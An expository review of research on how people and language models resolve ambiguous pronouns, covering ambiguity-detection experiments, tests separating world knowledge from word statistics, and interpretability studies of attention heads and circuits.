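| Clear version | Ambiguous version |
|---|---|
| Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian | Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian |
| The aunt told Sarah that the daughter met with her | The aunt told Sarah that the daughter liked her |
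| Abby called Jane because she wanted to apologize | Abby called Jane because she is leaving soon |
| Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one | Daniel baked the boy a cake before he had lunch |

Three crowd workers judged whether the pronoun in each sampled sentence definitely or probably referred to the first person mentioned, definitely or probably referred to the second, or was mostly ambiguous. On the clear sentences, they chose the intended person between 68% and 92% of the time, depending on the sentence type, with the cake sentences lowest. On the ambiguous ones, they mostly guessed with low confidence or answered that the pronoun was ambiguous. Four of the five older coreference programs Yuan and colleagues tested gave almost the same answers to the clear and ambiguous versions.

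In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave 1,930 of these sentences to GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, three times each, with the same instructions and five options that people had received. When a sentence was ambiguous, people's answers moved from the confident ends of the scale towards the middle. GPT-4o chose "mostly ambiguous" only slightly more often. Llama's answers hardly changed, and it also called many of the clear sentences ambiguous.

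Shore and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sentences for which all three answers were the same. Choosing among the five options at random would give a consistency of $5 \times (1/5)^3 = 4\%$.

| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.61% | 9.38% | 12.23 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 25.66% | 23.59% | 2.07 points |
| GPT-4o | 43.46% | 40.40% | 3.06 points |

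Shore and colleagues take the small drops as a sign that the models respond little to ambiguity. I put less weight on this measure than they do.

The human figure compares three different people, while each model's figure compares three runs of the same model. A model that recognized the ambiguity every time would answer "mostly ambiguous" in all three runs and so be perfectly consistent. The distribution of answers is better evidence, and it also shows a much smaller shift in the models than in people.

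The models' answers depended on the characters' gender, which should be irrelevant because it doesn't affect who the pronoun refers to in these sentences. On the clear sentences, counting only "definitely" answers as correct, GPT-4o got 52% right when the names and pronouns were male and 35% when they were female. Llama's figures were 48% and 29%, and people's were 53% and 49%.

### Answering or flagging ambiguity

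In a second experiment, Shore and colleagues dropped the five options. They either asked only the question ("Who upset Courtney?") or added an instruction that allowed the answer "Ambiguous". They measured how often each model resolved the clear sentences correctly and how often it detected ambiguity in the others. Instructions that raised one score generally lowered the other.

These two scores also give a minimum for how well a model tells the two kinds of sentence apart. If $c$ is the share of clear sentences it gets right, it can have called at most $1 - c$ of them ambiguous. If $d$ is the share of ambiguous sentences it detects, the difference between the two rates is at least

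$$d - (1 - c) = c + d - 1$$

The last column of the table gives this minimum in percentage points. Where it is negative, the scores don't show that the model can tell the sentences apart at all.

| Model and instruction | Clear sentences right | Ambiguity detected | Minimum difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% | −6 |
| Llama 3.1, answer "Ambiguous" if it is | 86.2% | 5.5% | −8 |
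| Llama 3.1, think step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% | 18 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% | 11 |
| GPT-4o, answer "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.9% | 83.4% | 25 |
| GPT-4o, stop and consider the context | 37.3% | 89.7% | 27 |
| GPT-4o, "can the ambiguity here be resolved" | 5.2% | 99.6% | 5 |

Much of the trade-off looks like a change in how readily the models answer "Ambiguous". The last instruction presupposes that the sentence is ambiguous, and GPT-4o answered "Ambiguous" almost every time. But readiness can't explain everything, because GPT-4o's answers also distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones to some extent. When instructed to stop and consider the context, it labeled 89.7% of the ambiguous sentences ambiguous and at most 62.7% of the clear ones.

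People seem to do far better, getting 76.8% of clear sentences right and detecting 78.5% of ambiguities. But Shore and colleagues count an answer like "probably Abby" as correct when the sentence is clear and as a detection when it is ambiguous, while the models had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous". If "probably" counts as doubt in both cases, people get only 50.9% of the clear sentences right, and their minimum difference is 29 points, close to GPT-4o's best. People forced to choose might have turned many of their "probably" answers into names, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o matches them, but it does make the size of the human advantage uncertain.

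### Plural pronouns and combined objects

Sometimes a pronoun's possible referents include a group, or something the text never mentions. In "He attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London", "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form, and people tend to choose the train. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentences like this and on simpler ones about groups.

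The models matched human preferences when the text named the possible referents. They assigned a higher probability to "they" as the next word after a sentence about a waiter and a waitress in a restaurant than after one about a waiter and a customer. People likewise group two characters more readily when their roles are similar.

The results for the unmentioned train were mixed. People use "it" more after "attached" than after "detached", but the models' preference for "it" over "them" was stronger after "detached". When the text continued "and sent the", Qwen2.5 gave the combined object a probability of 0.19 after verbs like "attached" and 0.05 after verbs like "detached". The choice of sentences favored this result, because Dang and colleagues kept only those in which the combined object was among the 15 most probable next words after the "attached" version. Even so, the difference might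 suggest that the model represents what attaching things produces.

They then asked two of the models about "it" in four ways. When asked to list every possible referent, Aya-Expanse always gave only one of the two parts, and Qwen2.5 gave both parts about half the time. When offered the engine, the boxcar, the train or "any of the above", the models rarely chose the last option. Yet when asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both answered yes for every sentence.

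A perfect score on the direct question is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could get one by counting the objects in each sentence. The models correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of control sentences, but these sentences, such as one about a chef who prepared a dish and served it, had only one object that "it" could refer to. The pairs about Abby and Brittney rule out this shortcut because both versions have the same number of candidates.

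The fourth question was whether "it" could be the combined object. The models answered yes about 60% of the time after verbs of joining, but Aya-Expanse answered yes almost as often after verbs of separating. For example, after an autoworker had removed the suspension from the chassis, the model answered that "it" could be the car. Mentioning the car in the question seems to have been enough for the model to treat it as a possible referent.

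### Whether people notice

People overlook ambiguity too. In good-enough processing, readers may never decide what a pronoun refers to, which is different from noticing that it has two possible readings. Dang and colleagues didn't test human participants, and they acknowledge that people might also have trouble with the questions.

Yuan's crowd workers noticed the ambiguity, but their instructions mentioned ambiguity and one of their options was labelled "mostly ambiguous". Their answers are a fair standard for models that receive the same instructions, but they don't show how often people would point out the ambiguity if simply asked who upset Courtney. A model that answers "Abby" to that question may therefore be doing what many people would do. The stronger evidence against the models is that their answers changed so little when they had the same five options as people.

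### Ambiguity that models don't mention

A model's activations may also contain information about an ambiguity that its answers don't mention. Shore and colleagues suggest that training may reward a confident guess more than an admission of doubt, which could explain the omission. Researchers have looked for such information with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. None of the following experiments used ambiguous pronouns.

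In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested models on variations of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person could have the telescope. If "dress" replaces "telescope", only the woman can plausibly have it. Four models of about 7 billion parameters averaged only 36% to 53% accuracy when asked whether such sentences were ambiguous. Probes on two of these models reached about 90%. But the last noun largely determined the right label, so a probe could succeed by learning which nouns name things people see with. Karamolegkou and colleagues also warn that the models may have memorized some of the original sentences.

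A probe can show whether information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. Their probes distinguished clear questions from questions that lacked a detail such as a time or place, with 91% to 97% accuracy. Altering a few of the most informative activations made models more likely to decline to answer or ask for clarification. This is causal evidence about the models' behavior, but the change may have altered the tendency to decline rather than a representation of ambiguity, because the researchers chose its direction by comparing questions that models had declined to answer with clear ones.

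The gap between answering and judging persists in larger models. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer without a year. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But they almost always answered when asked to, and even the Claude models sought clarification on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their success at recognizing ambiguity may partly reflect the same tendency to say "ambiguous" that GPT-4o showed with pronouns.

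### Reasoning models

A model that writes out its reasoning could check each candidate in turn before answering. Shore and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. When told to answer "Ambiguous" where appropriate, it detected 73.2% of the ambiguities and got 41.6% of the clear sentences right. When told to stop and consider the context, it scored 84.5% and 36.0%. The minimum difference between how often it answered "Ambiguous" for ambiguous sentences and for clear ones was about 15 points with the first instruction and 21 with the second, both smaller than GPT-4o's with the same instructions.

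Other tests suggest that reasoning training can make models less likely to express uncertainty unprompted. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, one of them about ambiguous pronouns, and measured how often models expressed uncertainty when they should. Two models with reasoning training did so 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, though their written reasoning often expressed doubt before a definite final answer. That average covers subjects from medicine to algebra, so the effect on pronouns alone could differ. A general instruction describing when not to answer made the models express uncertainty more often, which fits the large effect of instructions in the pronoun experiments.

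*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder pronoun test in which "ambiguous" is sometimes the right answer. Reasoning made little difference on this test. GPT-4o scored 51.7% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 58.3%, a gap of eight questions out of 120. On a counting task in the same collection, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini scored 90%. The pronoun scores combine clear and ambiguous passages, so they don't show which kind caused the errors.

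Reasoning may help more with questions that ask only for a judgment. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models strongly favored one answer, such as "Yes", when they had to judge ambiguity with a one-word answer. Their answers were more balanced when they could reason first, though the task remained hard. For models newer than o3, the closest evidence on pronouns comes from Hartmann's Reddit comments, where GPT-5 looked up the context far more often than it needed to. No one has reported how the strongest current models handle matched pairs like the one about Abby and Brittney.

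## Separating world knowledge from word statistics

Readers who choose the plausible referent may be using their knowledge of how things behave, or only their knowledge of which words go together, as in the passage about the old woman who falls. Vases break more often than rocks, so "the vase broke" is also a more probable phrase than "the rock broke".

Psychologists usually deal with a confound like this by measuring it and including it in the statistical analysis, as they do with word length and frequency. Until recently they had no good way to measure *distributional likelihood*, the probability of a whole string of words given patterns in text. Jones and Bergen (2024) used GPT-3 to measure it in *Does word knowledge account for the effect of world knowledge*. If GPT-3's probabilities predicted readers' choices as well as plausibility did, word statistics would be enough to explain those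 choices. If plausibility still helped predict the choices after accounting for GPT-3's probabilities, readers would seem to be drawing on another source.

### The rock and the vase

The experiment used 30 pairs of sentences like "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke" and "When the vase fell on the rock, it broke". The preferences for subjects and for parallel roles favor the rock in the first sentence and the vase in the second. Knowledge about rocks and vases favors the vase in both. Other pairs depended on properties such as weight, hardness, melting point and flammability. Jones and Bergen wrote new sentences to make it less likely that GPT-3 had been trained on them.

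The researchers ran preliminary studies instead of relying on their own intuitions about what was plausible. In one, students answered questions about sentences such as "When the purple vase fell on the green vase, it broke". Color doesn't affect how easily a vase breaks, so these answers measure the influence of the wording alone, or *linguistic bias*. In another, students answered questions with no ambiguous pronoun, such as "If a rock fell on a vase, which would be more likely to break?" These answers measure *world knowledge bias*. *The Role of Physical Inference in Pronoun Resolution* (Jones and Bergen, 2021), an earlier report on the project, gives the results for this item.

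| Sentence or question | Chose the second object |
|---|---|
| When the purple vase fell on the green vase, it broke | 10% |
| When the green vase fell on the purple vase, it broke | 0% |
| Reasoning question about a vase falling on a rock | 0% |
| Reasoning question about a rock falling on a vase | 100% |
| When the vase fell on the rock, it broke | 12.5% |
| When the rock fell on the vase, it broke | 95% |

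Swapping the objects should not change the answers in the linguistic study and should completely reverse those in the world knowledge study. Across all items, the share choosing the second object changed by an average of 19 percentage points in the linguistic study and 90 in the world knowledge study. Each study therefore mostly measured what it was meant to, though the supposedly equivalent objects weren't always equivalent.

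### GPT-3 as a statistical control

Jones and Bergen used partial scoring to get GPT-3's choices, as in the worked example about Paul and George. For "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke", GPT-3's probability of choosing the vase is

$$G = \sigma\big(\log P(\text{broke} \mid \ldots\text{the vase}) - \log P(\text{broke} \mid \ldots\text{the rock})\big)$$

They used text-davinci-002, a version from 2022. Later versions had also learned from human ratings of their answers, so their probabilities would reflect what raters liked as well as what people write. But text-davinci-002 had received extra training on users' requests, so it is a slightly impure measure of text statistics.

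In the main experiment, 41 people read one version of each sentence and answered a question such as "What broke?" The analysis predicted the probability $p$ that a person would choose the second object from world knowledge bias $W$, linguistic bias $L$ and GPT-3's probability $G$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_W W + \beta_L L + \beta_G G$$

The full analysis also allowed for differences between participants and between items. To find out whether a predictor such as $W$ adds anything, researchers fit the equation with and without it and compare how probable each version makes the observed answers:

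$$\chi^2 = 2\,(\ln \mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} - \ln \mathcal{L}_{\text{without}})$$

A useless predictor would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20.

| Predictor added | Predictors already included | $\chi^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic bias | None | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | Linguistic bias | 20.1 | < 0.001 |
| World knowledge | Linguistic bias | 65.2 | < 0.001 |
| World knowledge | Linguistic bias and GPT-3 | 50.6 | < 0.001 |
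| GPT-3 | Linguistic bias and world knowledge | 2.8 | 0.09 |

GPT-3 predicted people's choices somewhat, but it added little once the analysis included the plausibility judgments. The judgments added a great deal even with GPT-3 already in the analysis. In the full equation, $\beta_W$ was 5.56, so a change from complete agreement on the first object to complete agreement on the second multiplied the odds of choosing the second by $e^{5.56} \approx 260$. The corresponding figure for GPT-3 was about 4, which wasn't reliably different from no effect.

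Readers may still have used grammatical role, even though linguistic bias showed no effect. The wording favored the first object in nearly every item, and by design about equally in both versions, so this preference varied too little to explain why people answered one sentence differently from another.

Asking "What broke?" might also have prompted people to think about fragility, so Jones and Bergen ran a follow-up with 28 people. They placed the sentences in longer passages, moved the questions to a separate page and mixed them with unrelated questions. World knowledge again predicted people's choices beyond what GPT-3 and linguistic bias explained, though participants still had to answer a question about the pronoun.

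### GPT-3's mistakes

GPT-3 chose the plausible object in 44 of the 60 sentences (73%), compared with 85% for people. Its 16 errors fell into two groups of eight.

Eight of GPT-3's errors came from four pairs in which it got both versions wrong. The pairs were about whether a lime or a can of tomatoes gets squashed in a shopping bag, whether a shirt or a book gets creased in a suitcase, whether cardboard or steel boxes get crushed in a moving van, and whether keys or coins make a hole in a pocket. All four involve objects pressing or rubbing against each other inside a container over time. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-3 couldn't represent such drawn-out interactions in enough detail. That seems reasonable, though they noticed the pattern after the fact and it rests on four pairs. Word association might explain the error about the tomatoes, since tomatoes are easily squashed, but it wouldn't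 lead a model to choose the steel boxes over the cardboard ones.

The other eight errors came from eight different pairs. In each pair, GPT-3 chose the second object both times, which in six cases went against the preference people showed in the linguistic study. GPT-3 seems to have followed a different cue in the wording from the one people follow, possibly recency.

GPT-3 got both sentences right in 18 of the 30 pairs (60%), well above the 25% expected from guessing, so its probabilities reflected quite a lot about which objects break, burn or melt. But in the eight pairs where it chose the same answer both times, it got one sentence right without distinguishing the two situations.

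### Reading times without a question

A second experiment tested whether readers use physical knowledge to interpret a pronoun when nobody asks them about it. Jones and Bergen had 141 people read passages a few words at a time, pressing a key to reveal each piece. After "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke", a sentence said that either the vase or the rock was still intact. If readers had taken "it" to be the vase, they should be surprised to read that the vase was intact and slow down.

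Reading slowed by 55 milliseconds in the piece of text just after the contradiction. The effect of world knowledge there was statistically reliable ($\chi^2 = 9.94$, $p = 0.006$) after correction for testing four pieces of text. Other participants read passages that named the object that broke, such as "the rock broke", and showed no similar delay when they read that the vase was intact. The words "the vase was still intact" therefore didn't cause the delay on their own.

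Jones and Bergen then added GPT-3's surprisal for that piece of text and the three before it to the analysis. The effect of world knowledge barely changed ($\chi^2 = 9.87$). GPT-3's surprisal appeared to be higher when the intact object was the one that should have broken, but it didn't predict how long people took. These results are weaker evidence against word statistics than they may seem, because the analysis already included the reading time for the same words in the unambiguous passages, which would have absorbed much of the ordinary effect of predictability.

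They conclude that readers had already identified "it" as the vase. This would count against the view that people do such reasoning only when a task demands it, and against good-enough processing, at least for short passages like these. But a reader who had left "it" undecided could also have slowed down, because learning that the vase is intact means concluding that the rock broke, which is hard to believe. When the text has already mentioned the broken rock, that difficulty comes earlier. Either way, people used physical knowledge without being asked to, but the delay doesn't establish when they decided what "it" referred to.

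The experiment also leaves open how the knowledge takes effect. Readers might first choose a referent from the wording and then reject it if it is too implausible, or their knowledge might shape what they expect before they reach the pronoun. Jones and Bergen propose testing this with less one-sided cases, such as a glass falling on a vase. Even a slight difference in fragility should shift some choices if knowledge shapes expectations, but not if readers use it only to reject absurd readings.

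### What the leftover effect supports

If GPT-3 had predicted people's choices so well that the plausibility judgments added nothing, that would have shown that text contains enough information to produce those choices. Nobody could then cite the choices as proof that readers *need* another source. But it wouldn't have shown that readers use text statistics, because a person who imagines a rock landing on a vase gives the same answer as one who has learned that "vase" and "broke" go together.

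Even the claim that text is enough would need qualifying, because GPT-3 learned from about 2,000 times as many words as a child encounters by the age of ten. It was trained on more than 200 billion words, while Jones and Bergen cite estimates of 30 to 110 million for a child. A pattern that GPT-3 can find might therefore be undetectable in what a person hears and reads.

Jones and Bergen infer that people use information that isn't available in language, because an effect remains after controlling for GPT-3's predictions. This follows only if GPT-3 had learned everything relevant that can be learned from text. If it hadn't, the control removes only part of the influence of what people learn from language, and the rest shows up as an effect of whatever else correlates with it.

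Their own figures show how this could happen. World knowledge bias correlated at 0.714 with people's choices and 0.548 with GPT-3's probabilities, which correlated at 0.482 with people's choices. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how strongly plausibility and choices are still related once GPT-3 is held constant:

$$\frac{0.714 - 0.548 \times 0.482}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.548^2)(1 - 0.482^2)}} \approx 0.61$$

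A single hidden quantity could drive all three measures. If it correlated at 0.90 with the plausibility judgments, 0.61 with GPT-3 and 0.79 with people's choices, multiplying these in pairs would give 0.55, 0.71 and 0.48, the correlations in the study. The hidden quantity could be physical knowledge, or statistical knowledge that people have learned better than GPT-3 did. Most sets of three positive correlations can be matched this way, so the match isn't evidence that a single quantity exists, but it does show that a large leftover effect is compatible with one. The plausibility judgments can't be used to separate physical from statistical knowledge, because the students who gave them had also spent their lives hearing and reading about vases.

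How much of people's choices text statistics appear to explain depends on the language model used. When Jones and Bergen used BERT as the control in 2021, its predictions correlated at only 0.14 with people's choices, and including them barely reduced the $\chi^2$ for world knowledge, from 65.7 to 65.5. Including GPT-3's predictions reduced it from 65.2 to 50.6. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the BERT analysis compared the probabilities of the objects' names in the gap, which favors common words. Still, the BERT result alone would have suggested that text statistics explain almost nothing about these choices.

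Text may lack some physical knowledge because people seldom write down what anyone can see, such as that a rock is harder than a vase. Jones and Bergen argue that this limits, in principle, how well a model trained only on language can match human understanding. But they grant that a much larger model might capture all the variation they attribute to world knowledge.

### Newer models as controls

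No one seems to have published a rerun of the rock and vase experiments with a stronger model. The nearest equivalent is *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, including Jones, 2026). It repeats a similar study that also used text-davinci-002 as its control. In its stories, one character puts a book in a box, and another moves it to a basket while the first is either present or absent. The story ends with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the reader or model has to fill in the place.

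One study compared answers from 613 people with those of 41 open models on stories in which an object is moved and a character, John, may or may not see it happen. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The best model chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and no model's probabilities accounted for the effect of John's knowledge on human answers. Larger models did better, gaining about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The best model trailed people by about the same amount, so larger models could plausibly close the gap. The study did not test the strongest commercial systems.

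The method produced a different result for the effect of the verb. People chose the box, where John had left the book, more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". Many models did too, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or false, and that both people and models could learn this from text. Word statistics would therefore be enough to explain the average human effect, though this doesn't show that people rely on them.

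Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested a related ambiguity in Turkish. In a sentence that translates roughly as "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong", either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. People chose the noun in the bodyguard's position 65.2% of the time when plausibility favored it and 26.3% when it didn't. A Turkish version of GPT-2 chose it 30% of the time in both cases. A small Turkish language model based on DeepSeek-R1 chose it more often when plausibility favored it (60% versus 50%), while Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, chose it less often (70% versus 90%).

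None of these differences in the models' choices was statistically reliable, and Qwen3 was tested on only 20 sentences. Measured by average log probability per token, Qwen3's preference shifted in the wrong direction by 5.74, or a factor of about 300 in probability for every token. That shift is suspiciously large for a choice between two acceptable readings, and may reflect how natural the test phrases were more than how Qwen3 interprets the sentences.

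Much stronger models have the kind of knowledge GPT-3 lacked. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday scenes, such as whether a glass on a table breaks when somebody bumps the lamp. People got 71% right, GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. DeepSeek-R1 takes only text as input, so its score counts against a fixed limit on what a model can learn about physical events without seeing them. But it was also trained extensively on tasks beyond predicting text, so its score doesn't measure word statistics alone.

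If a model like this replaced GPT-3 in the rock and vase experiment, the leftover effect might well disappear, even though nothing about the human readers would have changed. The students' plausibility judgments were nearly unanimous for most items, so a model that always chose the plausible object would produce almost the same numbers, and the regression couldn't separate the effects of the two predictors. In other experiments, a stronger model could be a worse control. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 matched people's answers less closely than Gemma 4 12B, a small open model that got only 61% right, because they avoided mistakes that people often make.

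### Right answers for the wrong reason

Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, question whether tests such as Winograd schemas show that anyone, human or machine, has used a model of the situation. They found that language models sometimes answered questions about everyday situations correctly for the wrong reason. Because a single right answer can't reveal this, the experimenter has to change the question and see whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. By this standard, eight of GPT-3's 44 right answers about rocks, vases and other objects were right for the wrong reason, because GPT-3 gave the same answer when the situation was reversed.

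The 2026 experiments apply the idea in several ways, such as changing a detail that should change the answer. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, both tend to give the same answer, although the soup should be cooling. Their correct answers to the first version therefore don't show that they tracked where the soup was.

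Another test is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. With coffee on the table instead of soup, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but with stew, fewer than 1% did. Studdiford and Lupyan also gave people the outcome and asked for the cause. Told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, people could usually infer that the soup was on the table, even though they often failed to predict that soup on the table would get colder. Someone using one general model of stoves and soup should be able to do both.

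In a second group, people often repeated a mistake when the same question came up again, and some wrote justifications for it, so these errors weren't just lapses of attention. But calling them mistakes depends on the experimenter's view of what is relevant. Readers expect neighboring sentences to be connected, as the experiments on coherence relations showed. Someone who reads that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. People seldom heat a cup of coffee on a stove, so on this reading the change from coffee to stew is relevant because it changes what Ali is probably doing.

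Studdiford and Lupyan used patching to look for the reason inside the models. For each attention head, they estimated how much replacing its output with one from a different scene would change the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. In some replacement scenes, the right answer was different, as when "The painting is North of Ali" became "The painting is South of Ali". In others, only the content changed, as when the painting became a mountain. They called a head *abstraction-sensitive* if the first kind of replacement had more effect and *content-sensitive* if the second did.

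Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off growing numbers of heads by setting their outputs to zero. In Gemma 4 12B, switching off content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less of this effect than switching off random heads. The pattern held on average across 15 models. They conclude that the models resemble people because the models match patterns in the content, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

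The intervention is good evidence that these heads matter, but it is less clear what it shows about world models. A network that represents a scene must track which objects are in it, and a head that carries this information could easily count as content-sensitive. Switching off that head would damage even a system that reasoned from a proper model of the scene. The estimates used to sort the heads covered only their direct effect on the answer, so they could have missed a head that passes abstract information to later heads.

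People can also match patterns without relying on word statistics. Someone who expects the vase to break may have learned the pattern from dropped plates and glasses, not from sentences. The content effects that Studdiford and Lupyan found are therefore compatible with Jones and Bergen's claim that people use knowledge from outside language. Readers also could have produced the rock and vase results without simulating the fall, since a remembered pattern about fragile things would lead them to the same choice.

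## Attention heads that link pronouns to their antecedents

A model that picks the vase may have linked "it" to "vase" internally, or may only have assigned a high probability to the phrase "the vase broke". We can't tell which from its answers alone. Attention heads are the obvious place to look for a link, because they are the only components that move information from one word to another.

### Heads that attend to the antecedent

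The simplest method is to record where each head's attention goes. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, did this for the 144 heads of the smaller standard version of BERT. Using texts annotated for coreference, they checked whether each head, when processing a repeated mention of a person or thing, gave the most attention to one of that mention's antecedents. The fourth head in layer 5 did so most often.

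| Method | All mentions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest other mention | 27% | 29% |
| Choose the nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% |
| Match words, then number, gender and person | 69% | 70% |
| BERT's best head | 65% | 64% |

BERT was trained only to fill in hidden words and to judge whether two passages belonged together, not to link pronouns to their antecedents. But a short list of matching rules did slightly better than the attention head, so a head could reach 64% accuracy on pronouns without any information about the situation the text describes.

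Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, had already tried something similar on harder material. They collected Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people of the same gender, and tested the attention heads of a transformer trained to translate English into German. The best of its 48 heads scored 55.0 on F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds. Choosing a name at random scored 41.5, choosing the nearest name scored 46.4, and a rule that matched grammatical roles scored 65.2.

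The head was right on about 45% of the examples that the rule got wrong, so it wasn't just a poor copy of that rule. The rule was right on about 57% of the examples that the head got wrong. Webster and colleagues also noticed that different heads specialized in coreference in different models, so researchers have to search for the head again in each model.

### English and French, layer by layer

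Schulz compared internal vectors instead of attention weights. The test used 16 ambiguous sentences in parallel English and French versions, like the ones that English readers tend to resolve to the subject and French readers to the object. BERT processed the English sentences and CamemBERT, a similar model trained on French, processed the French ones. At each of the 12 layers, Schulz measured how similar the pronoun's vector was to the vector for each candidate, using the cosine of the angle between them:

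$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The model's "object bias" for a sentence was the pronoun's similarity to the object minus its similarity to the subject. If the two similarities were 0.62 and 0.57, for example, the bias would be 0.05.

This bias correlated with readers' choices at 0.72 to 0.75 in layers 9 to 11. The correlation was 0.50 in the first layer and −0.43 in layer 7, where the models tended to favor the opposite choice from readers. In layer 12 it was about zero, and both models favored the object in general. Schulz suggests that the models learn the preferences of each language but that other constraints interfere with these preferences at the output.

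The correlations seem to combine the English and French sentences, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose people chose the object 40% of the time for every English sentence and 70% of the time for every French one. If CamemBERT's scores in some layer were all slightly higher than BERT's, the correlation would be positive, and it could be high even if neither model's scores depended on the particular sentence. Two separately trained models could easily differ like this, and the direction of the difference could change from one layer to the next. Schulz found the same pattern in a further analysis of individual sentences, but that analysis still compared one English model with one French model.

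### Why these measurements don't show what a model uses

A large attention weight may have little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to a marker that separates passages and carries no meaning of its own. They estimated that slightly changing the weights on this marker would hardly change BERT's predictions. Their explanation is that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For instance, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and it mostly attends to the marker when the current word isn't a noun.

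In the same way, the rest of the network might not use whatever a head copies from "George" to "he". *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) similarly advises against treating pictures of attention, which researchers often select to illustrate a pattern, as definitive evidence.

Another problem with similarity scores is that researchers compute them, but the model may not. BERT doesn't have to compare the vectors for "he" and "engineer" to predict a word. Two vectors can also be similar because the words are both singular, both refer to people, or appear close together in the sentence. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change an activation and see whether the prediction changes.

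### A circuit for repeated names

The best-known study of this kind contains no pronouns. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 heads, which work roughly as follows:

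1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the last word, "to", other heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues examined the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights. They calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among a name mover's five strongest predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

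They also found that patching can make a component that matters in normal use look unimportant. When they switched off all the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because heads that had previously done little took over the copying.

The procedure amounts to "choose the name that occurred only once", which is a shortcut. Wang and colleagues tested it by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Mary is still the obvious recipient, but both names now occur twice, and the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, the error rate was 0.4%. The model still got most of the harder sentences right, so it must have had other information too.

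Two attention heads are enough to carry out the basic rule of choosing the name that isn't repeated. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a network with one layer and two heads on bare sequences such as "John Mary John", where the answer is "Mary". The network got every sequence right, with no information about shops or gifts. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. The network had trained on all 60 possible sequences, so the result doesn't show that the heads would extend the rule to new names.

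### Circuits for "he" and "she"

In 2023 Chris Mathwin and colleagues looked for the part of GPT-2 small that completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They used an automated method that removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the method, describes the part they found as working in three steps. The first layer processes the name. Two heads in later layers attend from "is" to the name and bring information about it to "is". Two heads near the output then attend to "is" and produce the pronoun.

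The last two heads therefore never attend to "Dave". An attention map for the final word would show a link to "is", so someone looking for a head that connects the pronoun with its antecedent could miss the route. *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that work on one position at a time, also matter more here than in the circuit for repeated names. The MLP in layer 7, at "is", received more connections than any other component.

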